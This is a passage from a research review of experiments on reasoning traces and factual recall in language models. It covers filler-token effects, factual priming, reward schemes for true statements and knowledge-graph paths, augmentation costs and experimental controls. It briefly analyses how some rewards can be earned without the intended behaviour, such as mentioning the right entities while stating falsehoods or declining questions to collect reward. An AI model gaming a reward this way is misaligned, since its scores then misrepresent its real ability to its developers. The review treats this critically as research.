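The researchers also tried a trace that contained "Let me think." only once, because the model might simply work better in thinking mode, perhaps from seeing more examples of that mode in training. This trace did worse than the repeated phrase, so the length of the filler mattered as well as the mode. One question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model's own trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model could not carry out, yet the model correctly answered 2018. It also answered correctly after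 the long filler, but not after the single phrase or with thinking off.

Adding filler improved performance on SimpleQA-Verified until the input was about 2,048 tokens long. Performance then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

Gekhman and colleagues stress that filler never matched real traces, but it came close on a single attempt. With real traces, the model scored 27.9% on 975 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 56.9% on 961 of the EntityQuestions questions. Filler accounted for roughly 60% to 85% of the single-attempt gain on the first set and at least 75% on the second, depending on how filler did on the few excluded questions. The advantage of real traces must therefore come mostly over many attempts. This makes sense because filler gives the model nearly the same context each time, whereas real traces can bring up different facts.

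*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that rows of filler dots made large models more accurate on several tasks, including two-hop questions and systems of equations, even though the models hadn't been trained to use them. As the rows got longer, the benefit again grew, leveled off and then shrank. Better two-hop scores with a trace therefore don't prove that the model drew an inference from what it wrote.

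### Supplying only the recalled facts

In the next experiment, Gekhman and colleagues had a language model extract the facts from each trace. They removed facts that repeated the question or linked it to either the correct answer or the answer the model had given. They then gave Gemini the remaining facts, either in place of its trace or as extra context with thinking off.

Both versions did considerably better than controls with meaningless text of about the same length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with the list worked as well as full thinking and used far fewer tokens. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming, after the psychological finding that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

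The lists could still mention the answer in a different context, making it available as a candidate. A stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank but remained well above the control, so the answer's presence in the lists doesn't explain all of the benefit.

It can also be hard to tell whether a fact in the trace is a cue or a step in a chain. Gemini answered wrongly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off. Its trace listed the kings in order, and when the researchers supplied that list without the statement about the tenth, the model named him correctly. They treat this as priming, but the model may also have continued a sequence it had learned in that order. If so, the earlier kings are more than a hint, because they let the model reach the tenth by forward recall when it can't name him directly.

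The control for length, which repeats one meaningless sentence many times, doesn't show whether the facts have to be relevant to the question. A list of equally varied facts from another question's trace would test that better.

### When a recalled fact is false

A model that supplies its own cues can also produce false ones that lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact extracted from the reasoning traces. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They left out traces that had no facts or that the checker could not judge.

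| | Correct answers after clean traces | Correct answers after hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference could come from hard questions, on which a model is more likely to get both the facts and the answer wrong. The checker may add to the problem by labeling some true but obscure facts as incorrect, because it was told to do so whenever it found no evidence for a fact. The researchers checked 20 of its labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but a checker with a 14% error rate would still pass that test about 5% of the time.

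To adjust for difficulty, they compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, using only questions with at least 10 traces of each kind. They plotted accuracy after hallucinated traces against accuracy after clean ones and fitted a line. The slope would be about 1 if false facts made no difference, but it was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the EntityQuestions line passed through zero, a question with 70% accuracy after clean traces would have about 60% after hallucinated ones. That gap is much smaller than the one in the table, so difficulty probably explains most of the raw difference on EntityQuestions.

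Even these slopes may overstate the effect. If false facts did no harm, questions ranged evenly from impossible to certain, and each had only 10 clean traces, chance errors in the clean scores would flatten the slope from 1 to about 0.83. With 50 clean traces per question, the slope would be 0.96. Ten was the minimum, so chance probably explains only part of the result.

A simulation of choosing among traces gives better evidence, because it calculates accuracy separately for each question before averaging:

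| Traces used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose stated facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Choosing traces with verified facts added 3.4 and 2.9 percentage points. Excluding false facts accounts for 1.1 and 1.4 points of these gains, and choosing traces that state any facts accounts for the rest. A practical drawback is that a system that can search the web for every fact in a trace could search for the answer instead.

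None of this proves that the false fact caused the wrong answer. Within a single question, an early mistake could lead to both. Researchers could test this by changing a true fact in a trace to a false one and having the model answer again.

### Would a syllogism survive the same edits?

These experiments provide little evidence about inference. The questions are mostly single-hop and concern facts from pretraining, and Gekhman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning of their own. A syllogism about gruds needs the right premises, so many true facts about gruds may not help if none connects gruds to abmes.

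The same kind of editing would work on the model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained. Suppose it correctly answers "What property do gruds have?" with "rony". We replace its trace, make it answer immediately, and see what changes:

| New trace | If computation is enough | If related facts are enough | If the model infers the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler of the same length | Rony | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |
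| True facts about gruds and abmes that don't imply the answer | Rony | Rony | Usually wrong |
| False premises that make gruds a type of femp, which has a different property | Rony | Unclear | The property of femps |

The model has to answer immediately because it learned from its bootstrapping examples to correct false statements, and it might correct the premise if it could write more first. Testing with false premises alone would not be enough, since a capable model can usually follow premises in its context even if it normally reaches the answer in some other way. The filler test shows whether the model needs the premises at all.

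Filler would probably help little here. The models that Balesni and colleagues finetuned stayed at chance when they had to combine facts from separate documents without writing out their reasoning, and filler helps only if the network can combine the facts internally. But the results with dots came from much larger models, so this is a guess. The search that ends with Dominic Mullins looks like real checking, but testing an edited trace would again give better evidence than how the original reads.

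### Right answers from wrong facts

If clean and hallucinated traces were equally common, 39% of the correct answers on SimpleQA-Verified and 31% of those on EntityQuestions would follow a trace containing at least one false fact. A correctness reward would reinforce those traces, including their false facts.

For example, a model that wrongly recalls that dogs are birds will still answer correctly if the question is about a property that all animals share. Rewarding that answer reinforces the mistake, and the model may then use it when a later question is about wings.

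Such accidents average out over many samples, but the training signal against false facts can still be weak. Suppose a model answers correctly after 70% of clean traces and 60% of hallucinated ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Its overall accuracy is 0.65, so the average weight on a hallucinated trace is only 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05, compared with −0.2 for the false statement about gruds in the earlier example.

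In *Thinking to recall*, a summary of the research for Google's website, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) suggest rewarding factually supported steps during training. Other researchers had already tried this by checking either whether the facts in a trace are true or whether it mentions the right ones.

### Rewarding true statements

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with a reward for true statements in their reasoning traces. GPT-4o-mini splits each trace into separate facts and checks them against Wikipedia, and the model being trained earns between 0 and 1 point for the share that is supported. It also gets 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for declining to answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer, and gains or loses 1 for format.

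The main reported result is that the rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 20.3 percentage points for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The published percentages are based on 300 questions, so we can convert them to counts. The last column shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5 | 234 | 61 | 40.9% |
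| Format only | 6 | 222 | 72 | 39.4% |
| Format and true facts | 6 | 242 | 52 | 47.5% |
| Format and answer | 6 | 182 | 112 | 38.9% |
| All three | 5 | 173 | 122 | 36.9% |
| All three, with −1 for declining | 3 | 236 | 61 | 34.9% |

After training, the model declined 61 more questions and got 61 fewer wrong, but it gave no more correct answers than before. The reward for declining explains the improvement, which disappeared when the researchers replaced that reward with a penalty. Rewarding true facts without rewarding the answer produced more wrong answers on SimpleQA than rewarding format alone, though it gave the best GPQA score.

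A reward of 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for saying "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer could make it harder to teach a model to infer new facts, even though declining is often preferable to inventing an answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which exceeds the 1 point for declining only if p is above two thirds. A model that solves few syllogisms early in training would therefore learn to decline instead of trying to solve them.

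The reward for true facts also doesn't depend on their relevance. A trace that states one true but useless fact gets the full point, while a trace with nine true facts and one false one gets 0.9. Ren and colleagues report that the share of supported facts rose during training and responses became much shorter. They interpret the shorter responses as a sign that the model had learned what it doesn't know, but the same trends would appear if the model just stated fewer facts and chose ones it was more likely to get right.

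### Rewarding the right path

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, so a multi-hop question corresponds to a path through it. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used such paths to reward medical reasoning. Their reward depends on coverage, the share of the words naming the path's entities that appear in the trace:

path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 (if at least two of the words appear)

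The maximum reward is 1.5, and repetitive traces get less. For the path from gruds to abmes to rony, a trace containing all three words gets 1.5, even if it says "gruds are not abmes, and no abme is rony." A trace that only repeats the question and states the answer mentions two of the three words and gets 1.1. The reward therefore encourages the model to mention the right entities, regardless of what it says about them.

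Kansal and Jha first finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 19,660 multiple-choice medical questions with worked reasoning, then compared rewards on another 5,000:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only (right 1, wrong 0) | 79.46% |
| Answer only (right 0.1, wrong −1) | 79.54% |
| Path and answer (right 1, wrong 0) | 68.03% |
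| Path and answer (right 0.1, wrong −1) | 82.20% |
| Every reward they tried, combined | 55.21% |

The best combination beat the best answer-only reward by 2.7 points. Kansal and Jha credit the heavier penalty for wrong answers with making the path reward work. That is hard to reconcile with their use of GRPO, which depends only on differences between rewards. The reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by 1 under the first scheme and 1.1 under the second, so the two should train the model in almost the same way. They did without the path reward, but finished 14 points apart when it was added, which suggests that the training was unstable or that something else differed between the runs. The 2.7-point gain is therefore weak evidence that adding the path reward helps.

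A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the winning reward on paths of at most three hops beat a model that had only supervised finetuning by 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions. That comparison measures the benefit of the whole reinforcement learning stage but doesn't isolate the path reward's contribution.

*Repair Before Reinforce* (Fonseka and Jha, 2026) gives the path reward only when the answer is correct, so a model can't earn it by mentioning the right entities and then choosing the wrong option. The path reward still doesn't check for truth, and it can add up to 1.5, compared with 0.1 for a correct answer alone.

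Their main finding is that reinforcement learning helped more after they repaired gaps in the model's knowledge of single facts. They finetuned Qwen3-14B on about 6,000 single facts for each of two diseases, then gave it extra examples of the facts it still got wrong until it answered every test question correctly, excluding facts that were invalid or that it could not learn. Reinforcement learning then added 1.3 to 3.3 points on questions of three to five hops, compared with 0.1 to 1.2 points for models without this repair. Small gaps in single facts add up, since a model that recalls each fact 97% of the time recalls five in a row only 86% of the time. But every reinforcement learning run used the path reward, so this experiment doesn't show whether rewarding only the answer would have done as well.

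These methods take a lot of work and computing power to set up. For one disease, Fonseka and Jha extracted a knowledge graph from about 26,000 articles. Several language models wrote and checked the questions, and the repair took nine or ten rounds of testing and finetuning. Reinforcement learning ran on four H200 GPUs. Ren and colleagues' method needs no graph, but another model must check every fact in every sampled trace.

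For gruds and abmes, a program could avoid most of this cost by checking traces against the researchers' own list of facts. It could reward a trace only if the recalled statements are true and lead to a correct answer. It would have to allow for the wrong guesses and corrections that the bootstrapping examples encourage, or it would penalize the model for checking candidates. This reward would also make the traces less useful as evidence, because a model trained to write the right premises might write them whether or not its answer depends on them.

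## When is this better than adding derived facts to the training data or the prompt?

A model trained to reason over its facts infers an implied fact only when a question requires it. Developers can instead draw the inferences in advance and train the model on them, which is called augmentation, or put the facts in the prompt. The best choice depends largely on how well they can predict the questions and how many they expect.

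### Training on reversed text

The simplest augmentation involves no inference. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once in its normal order and once backwards. They kept names intact, so "Dominic Mullins swam with the Kraken" would become "Kraken the with swam Dominic Mullins". In another version, they cut the text into random pieces of up to 25 tokens and reversed only the order of the pieces. Both versions make the model predict the name after the description.

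Golovneva and colleagues tested this method on invented celebrities whose training sentences put the name first. After ordinary finetuning, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model never gave the right name for a description. When the finetuning data also included copies of the sentences with their pieces reordered, the model gave the right name 99% of the time. The method doubles the amount of training text, but no model has to write the added text. The reasoning model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained did far worse on a similar test, though the comparison is rough because the models differ and Golovneva and colleagues accepted the name anywhere in the first 64 tokens of the response.

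Reversing a text helps only with problems caused by its order. On 100,000 invented biographies, a model pretrained with the reversed text could name 99.8% of people from all six of their attributes but none from a birth date alone. The name comes after all the attributes in the reversed text, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. Reversal also can't supply the conclusion of a syllogism. If one document contains "gruds are abmes" and another contains "abmes are rony", reordering the words in each never brings "gruds" and "rony" together.

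### Training on a model's own inferences

Before derived facts can be added to the training data, a model has to write them. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) have a model read a statement and write others that follow from it or contradict it. The model then estimates the probability that each is true. The method keeps the most probable set that contains no contradictions and finetunes the model on it. If the original statement comes from a trusted source, the method treats it as true and discards whatever conflicts with it.

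Akyürek and colleagues used a general prompt that did not ask for reversals to generate derived facts for finetuning. With training statements that named celebrities' parents, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters answered 48.3% of the reversed questions, compared with 2.2% after ordinary finetuning. With descriptions of people that named the person first, accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 10.7%. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a prompt written for this benchmark could easily have produced all the test answers. The gap between their 10.7% and the 99% from reversed text suggests that it helps a great deal to know what kind of question is coming.

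They also tested updates that affect other facts. For example, a new British prime minister changes the answer to a question about the prime minister's wife. The model first recalled related facts and then combined them with the update. Accuracy was 41.7% with ten updates and 12.3% with 1,000, compared with 4.1% for ordinary finetuning on the same number. The method did not draw further inferences from its own inferences.

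Lampinen and colleagues use two prompts to generate augmented data. They use a local prompt to request rephrasings and reversals of a single sentence, and a global prompt, which includes the whole dataset, to request everything that follows from combining one document with the rest. Only the global prompt can connect gruds with rony when the two facts are in different documents.

### Facts that the augmentation leaves out

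Chaudhry and colleagues object that augmentation requires developers to know what kinds of inference to draw, must cover every fact, and helps little with facts it doesn't cover. Results from their second knowledge structure support the last point, and a larger experiment without reasoning traces gives stronger support.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of the people, they added text stating two-hop facts, such as when a person's friend was born. They tried nine formats for the added text, then trained the models to answer questions about three quarters of the people it covered.

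The best GPT-2 model answered 76% of the two-hop questions about the remaining covered people. For people without two-hop statements, accuracy was 1% to 2% in every format, although the model recalled 82% of the single facts about them. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at 1% to 2%, even for covered people. The models seem to have memorized particular combinations without learning to combine facts. They had 124 million parameters and answered without a reasoning trace, so a larger model might do better. However, baseline versions with up to 774 million parameters also failed.

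### How far can rewriting go?

Recent methods compensate for this by producing far more text. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven fixed prompts that ask a language model for outputs such as the implications of a text, a case study or a teacher's explanation. The prompts are repeated until they have produced the desired amount of text.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 120 million tokens of text from 200 Wikipedia passages, about 4,000 times their length, and was then trained on that text. Without the passages in the prompt, its accuracy on questions about them rose from 31.3% to 91.3%, almost matching the original model's 91.4% with the passages in the prompt. But the passages state the answers, so the questions mostly test stated facts rather than derived ones. The passages also total only about 30,000 tokens, which would easily fit in a prompt.

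MultiHop-RAG is closer to a test of implied facts, because its questions require information from several of 609 articles. Tang and colleagues trained two models on 15 million tokens of rewritten text from each of three methods. EntiGraph describes the relations between entities in a text, and Active Reading has a model devise its own study strategies for each document. The table shows accuracy without the articles in the prompt:

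| Rewritten text | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.9% | 73.2% |
| EntiGraph | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Active Reading | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| SPA | 86.6% | 88.4% |

These large gains show that augmentation can work without prompts designed for one kind of inference. But the high starting scores suggest that the models already knew or could guess many of the answers. The rewritten text may also have helped mainly by making facts from individual articles easier to recall. Tang and colleagues did not compare these models with one trained to reason, so the results don't show which approach handles multi-hop questions better.

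Reinforcement learning can also improve augmentation, by rewarding a model for writing text that raises another model's test scores. SEAL, which does this, did better than SPA on the Wikipedia questions when there was little text, but leveled off at 74.2%. Its rewritten text was much more repetitive, which probably explains why adding more of it stopped helping.

### Facts in the prompt

A developer who puts the facts in the prompt doesn't have to predict which inferences the model will need to make. In earlier experiments, putting the facts in the prompt usually worked better than plain finetuning. Chlon and Huang (2026) prove in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that if all the data fit in the prompt, finetuning can add at most what the model loses by using the prompt imperfectly. That loss can be large when the prompt is long or the question takes several steps.

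If the facts don't all fit in the prompt, a system can search for the relevant ones and include only those, which is called retrieval. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, using multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which came after the training data of their three 7-billion-parameter models. Guessing would give 25%. The original models scored 28% to 33%, models trained on the raw text scored 32% to 39%, and models given retrieved text in the prompt scored 65% to 75%.

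Finetuning on questions with answers did best, at 81% to 88%, but the training and test questions came from the same short pieces of text, so the training may have revealed some test answers. Retrieval can also miss facts when a question requires a chain of them. For example, a search for "gruds" may miss the statement that abmes are rony, because neither the question nor that statement mentions the link between them.

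The advantage of in-context learning may not extend to other kinds of task. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models invented formal languages (sets of strings that follow a fixed grammar), either by finetuning a model on example strings or by putting the strings in its prompt. They then measured how well the model's probabilities separated correct strings from strings with a single error.

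Finetuning usually did better than in-context learning on the language that the model had learned. When Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five of the grammar's rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked well only on the language most similar to the original. In-context ability also varied widely between models. It was good in Mistral-7B, for example, but little better than chance in Llama-3.1-8B.

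These results are evidence against a general rule that in-context learning is more flexible. They are weaker evidence about implied facts, since recognizing a pattern in strings is different from drawing a conclusion from two statements. The models also had no instruction tuning and at most 13 billion parameters. But the results suggest that developers should test their own model before relying on its prompt.

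### What each method costs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 facts and adds 20 derived statements of 50 tokens for each one. This adds 10 million training tokens. Answering 20,000 questions with a 500-token reasoning trace for each takes the same number of tokens.

This comparison understates the computation that augmentation needs. A model first has to write the derived statements, and training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one with the same model. If generating a token takes one unit, augmentation takes 40 million units, as much as 80,000 traces. With three passes through the training data, it takes as much as 200,000 traces. Actual prices will differ from these estimates, because generating tokens one at a time uses hardware less efficiently than training on many at once.

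Finding inferences across documents can take even more compute. A prompt containing all these facts would be 200,000 tokens long, so running it once per fact would mean processing 2 billion tokens. Caching the computation for the unchanging part of the prompt can avoid most of this work.

Twenty statements per fact may also be too few. If each fact leads to five others, there are 50,000 chains of two facts, 250,000 of three and 1.25 million of four. The developer's 200,000 statements could cover every chain of two facts but not every chain of three. A reasoning trace, by contrast, grows by only about one sentence for each extra step.

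Other ways to vary the training text take less computation. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) replaces random words in the input and still trains the model to predict the original next word. On questions about invented companies, this matched the accuracy of training on about ten times as much paraphrased text, with 15% of the computation. But accuracy was only about 27% with either method, and replacing words doesn't add implied facts.

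Training a model to reason also takes compute before it answers its first question. One pass of reinforcement learning over 974 questions, with eight 500-token traces per question, generates 3.9 million tokens. Training on them brings the total to about 16 million units of compute, so a few passes could take more compute than the augmentation. The developer may not have to repeat the reinforcement learning for new facts.

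| Method | What the developer needs in advance | Cost before the first question | Cost of each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | The facts and the kinds of inference to draw | At least 40 million units | A short answer |
| Trained reasoning | The facts, and questions with known answers about some of them | About 16 million units per pass | 500 units |
| All facts in the prompt | The facts | None | About 200,000 units, or less with reuse |
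| Ten retrieved facts in the prompt | The facts in searchable form | Building a search index | About 200 units |

The user also has to wait for the model to write a reasoning trace, and the model may recall a false premise. A developer can check derived statements for errors once before training, but every new trace can contain a new mistake. But derived statements in the training data are harder to update when facts change. If abmes stop being rony, further training has to correct every derived statement that depended on this, while a model that reasons should need only the one correction.

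Adding derived facts to the training data is a good choice for a stable set of facts with many predictable questions, especially questions that reverse a fact. Training the model to reason over the facts is more attractive when there are too many facts for a prompt and the questions are varied and take several steps. If the facts fit in the prompt, or a search reliably finds the right ones, it makes sense to try prompting first.

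### Combining the methods

Augmentation and trained reasoning do poorly on different questions, so a developer could use both. Writing one 50-token reversal for each of the 10,000 facts would take only 500,000 tokens. The model could then recall facts in either direction and chain them together in its reasoning trace.

Chaudhry and colleagues did not test this combination, and it seems no one else has published a test of it on finetuned facts. Two related combinations have worked. Pulivarthi and colleagues got their best results by replacing words in paraphrased text, and Kabra and colleagues in effect combined trained reasoning with facts in the prompt.

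Adding derived statements could also damage the recall that a trace depends on. Karmim and colleagues added two-hop statements about some people to a GPT-2 model's training data. In two of the formats they tried, the model recalled only 37% and 40% of single facts about the other people, compared with more than 90% without two-hop statements. They suggest that the added text, which made up 70% of the training mix, left too little room for the original biographies. A much smaller share of reversals might avoid this.

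## Which controls does a convincing experiment need?

Many things besides better reasoning can raise a model's score on implied facts. The model may recall the stated facts more reliably, put its answers in a form the grader accepts, or get unintended practice on the test facts. Each of these explanations needs its own control.

### Facts the model already knew or never learned

The model may have learned the answers in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that contaminated benchmarks had made the gains from reinforcement learning in mathematics unreliable, and that on freshly generated problems only accurate rewards helped. Zhu and colleagues note that other researchers had found that even random rewards recovered most of the gain on Qwen models. A control run with random rewards is therefore useful. If the model improves as much as it does with real rewards, the improvement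 can't depend on rewarding correct answers.

A model is unlikely to know invented facts before finetuning, unless they were published before it was trained. The invented celebrities in the reversal curse experiment have been public since 2023, so a newer model may have been trained on text about them. Researchers can test the model on the facts before finetuning, or invent new names.

The opposite problem is a model that never learned the premises. Suppose a model recalls each of two premises 80% of the time and draws the right conclusion whenever it recalls both. It will answer 64% of the two-step questions correctly. If reinforcement learning raises recall of each premise to 95%, the model will answer 90% correctly, a gain of 26 points with no improvement in combining facts. To detect this, researchers should test recall of each premise separately, before and after reinforcement learning,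 and also compute a score on only the implied facts whose premises the model knows.

Training and test questions may also ask for the same fact in different words. Yang and colleagues removed test questions of this kind.

That isn't strict enough for implied facts, because two questions can ask for different facts and still share a premise. "What property do dogs have?" and "What property do cats have?" both depend on what is true of mammals, so practice on one can help with the other. If the facts are invented, a program can list the premises of every question and keep whole trees out of the training questions.

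### How a reasoning trace can leak a test fact

A model can state the test facts in its own traces during training even if the test questions are kept out of the training data. Suppose the documents state that eagles are a type of bird, and the researchers withhold the question "What do birds include?" for the test. During reinforcement learning, the model might still write that eagles are birds while answering a different question, "What do mammals include?"

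1. The model considers eagles as a candidate and recalls that eagles are a type of bird.
2. It writes, "Birds include eagles, so eagles aren't mammals." The reversal is easy because the original fact is already in the context.
3. It goes on to find dogs and cats, and its final answer is correct.
4. If two of its eight attempts are correct, the baseline is 0.25, so every token in this trace gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75.
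5. The update makes "eagles" more likely after "Birds include". This is the answer to the test question, which the model has never been asked.

The sentence may also appear in failed traces, and training on those makes it less likely. These effects would cancel on average if the sentence had no connection with success, but a trace that is right about eagles is probably more likely to be right about other animals too. If traces with the sentence succeed 35% of the time, compared with 25% overall, the sentence's average weight is +0.10, and the effect builds up over training.

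There could be many opportunities for this. Eight traces for each of the 974 training questions make 7,792 traces. If each trace mentions ten of the 350 categories, each category comes up about 220 times on average in a single pass.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested this kind of leakage with false facts, which are useful because a general improvement in recall shouldn't make a model more likely to produce them. They trained six open models with GRPO on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. QuALITY's questions are about articles and short books, which the researchers first put into the models' weights by further pretraining.

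One study looked for false statements in traces that had reached the correct answer, and turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the false statement and three other wrong options. It then compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the update that rewarded the trace containing it. As a control, it did the same with false statements from traces on questions not used for training.

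After the reward, the models chose the false statements more often, by 5.7 percentage points on QuALITY and 4.0 on TriviaQA. The changes for the control statements were 0.5 and −0.1 points. The rewarded statements also became more probable as free text, and the models did not forget them during a second pass through the data. On QuALITY, a penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the effect by only half a point.

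On TriviaQA, the effect was almost the same whether or not the trace later corrected the false statement. This matters for Gemini because its example traces taught it to make confident mistakes and then correct them. The effect was also stronger on harder questions, probably because GRPO gives rare successes more weight.

The policy gradient does not depend on whether a statement is true, so a true implied fact in a rewarded trace should also become easier to recall. The effect could be larger than five points for a fact that comes up hundreds of times, since Atmakuru and Goyal took each statement from a single trace. But it could be smaller when the model has to produce an answer, which is harder than choosing an option. Their control statements also come from different questions, so training on the same topic may explain part of the effect. False statements from failed traces on the same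 questions would have been a closer control.

### What the opening phrases can prevent

Chaudhry and colleagues began the questions about each structure with a different phrase to keep the second structure out of the rewarded traces. The phrases were probably similar to the one in their published celebrity example, "Let us discuss knowledge relevant to Krenith." This method works only if the model has learned which names go with which phrase.

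Chaudhry and colleagues report that the phrases worked, but don't say how many names from the second structure appear in the training traces. A text search could count them, since all the names are invented. If the count is close to zero, leakage can't explain the out-of-distribution gain.

The training and test questions in the first structure share a phrase, so the leak in the eagles and mammals example could also happen there.

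The training and test celebrities didn't have separate phrases either. No test name was the correct answer to a training question, but writing test names in its traces could still help the model, because the way to find one celebrity was to go through the others.

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this did not matter, because the model scored about the same on strict reversals in the second structure. Their argument holds only if the two tests would be equally hard without leakage, and there is little reason to expect that. The model in the earlier calculation, which has a 2% chance of accepting each wrong name, would find 34% of answers among 120 names but only 13% among 350. The categories may also be easier because they belong to small trees and a question can have several right answers.

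Leakage could help even if the traces never state a reversed fact. When the model is rewarded for a trace in which it considers and rejects Dominic Mullins, it gets practice at proposing his name and recalling his description, and it needs to do both to find him when he is the answer. The celebrity result may therefore partly reflect practice on the test celebrities, although the low score shows that any such help was limited.

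Researchers could also measure leakage within a set of facts by choosing a random half of the test facts and having a program find every sentence in a trace that states one of them and give its tokens a weight of zero. Any difference between the two halves would measure the leakage.

Researchers could also ask the test questions without allowing a trace, before and after reinforcement learning. A model that has memorized an implied fact should give it immediately, while one that works it out should still need the trace. The second structure would show how much direct answers improve for other reasons.

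### Separating the trace, the reward and the examples

Reinforcement learning can improve recall and answer format without any reasoning, so a convincing experiment needs a control model that gets the same rewards but answers immediately. Researchers should also check whether this model reasons in its answers. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, its answers came to resemble its thinking. The original model rated them as more like its own thinking than its usual answers in 94% of comparisons. If the answers are lists of invented names, a strict length limit would leave no room for such reasoning.

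An arm without traces can also show that traces weren't needed. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of generated problems. They measured how much the model's answer depended on its trace by cutting the trace off after each token and making the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the model's answer after k tokens and p_T is its probability after the whole trace of T tokens, the score is:

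CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning, and JS is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score is zero if the probability of the answer stays the same throughout the reasoning, which means the answer was determined before the model started to write.

After training, the score was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. On tasks where the traces mattered little and were too vague for another model to follow, training without reasoning worked about as well as training with it, or better. Supervised training on a few good traces before reinforcement learning made the answers depend much more on the traces, which is encouraging for the bootstrapping stage.

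The same test would work on a syllogism. If we ask the model what property gruds have, "rony" should become likely only after the model has recalled that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. If "rony" is likely from the first word, the recalled premises aren't contributing to the answer. But a trace can also raise the probability of an answer just by stating it, so a high score doesn't prove inference.

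The example traces need a control too, because the model might learn to chain facts from them before it gets any reward. The natural control is a model that stops training after bootstrapping and answers with a trace. Cheng and colleagues used this design for their mixed questions, testing models after supervised training alone and again after reinforcement learning. Ma and Hewitt also included a model finetuned on correct traces without reinforcement learning. Training another model with reinforcement learning but no bootstrapping would show whether the reward can teach the skill without examples.

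Some of the examples should also come from a teacher that sees the documents but not the answers. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Qwen3-8B scored 95.1% on a mathematics test after training on traces written without the answer, but 78.9% when the prompt for the traces showed the answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. The score was 90.7% when the prompt showed the answer but included an instruction to derive it first. Most of the damage therefore came from the instruction to work towards a known answer, and can largely be avoided by changing the prompt. There was no such damage on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, so the effect on recalled facts could be small.

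### More tokens and more attempts

A reasoning trace gives the model extra computation, which filler text of the same length can control for. The trace can also contain many attempts at the answer. In one trace, the model listed 22 other names before it reached Dominic Mullins, so comparing that trace with a single direct answer is not fair.

A fairer comparison gives both models the same number of tokens. If a trace takes 500 tokens and a direct answer takes five, the model without a trace gets 100 attempts. Its most common answer could then be scored. Counting it as correct if any attempt succeeds would be too generous, because picking out a correct one requires the answer key. Yang and colleagues took the most common of 32 direct answers per question and found only a small gain, and using between 8 and 64 answers made little difference. This is as expected, since voting favors the answer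 the model already prefers.

For questions that require a search, researchers could also have the model check each direct answer in a separate prompt. If this works as well as a reasoning trace, the benefit comes from checking many candidates, and the model doesn't need to reason in one continuous text.

### When training damages the model

Finetuning can make a model worse at following instructions or writing long answers. If it damages the baseline in this way, later training may seem to teach a new skill when it only repairs the damage. Training on reasoning can also cause this damage. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) trained models on one benchmark and found that their scores on two others fell as training continued and their reasoning traces became shorter.

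A simple control is to put the relevant documents in each finetuned model's prompt and ask the test questions again. A model that now answers correctly can still do the reasoning and lacked only access to the facts. If a model still fails, its low score without the documents is poor evidence about how well it uses facts stored in its weights. Testing mathematics and instruction following after each training stage would show what else the training changed.

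### How far to trust the grader

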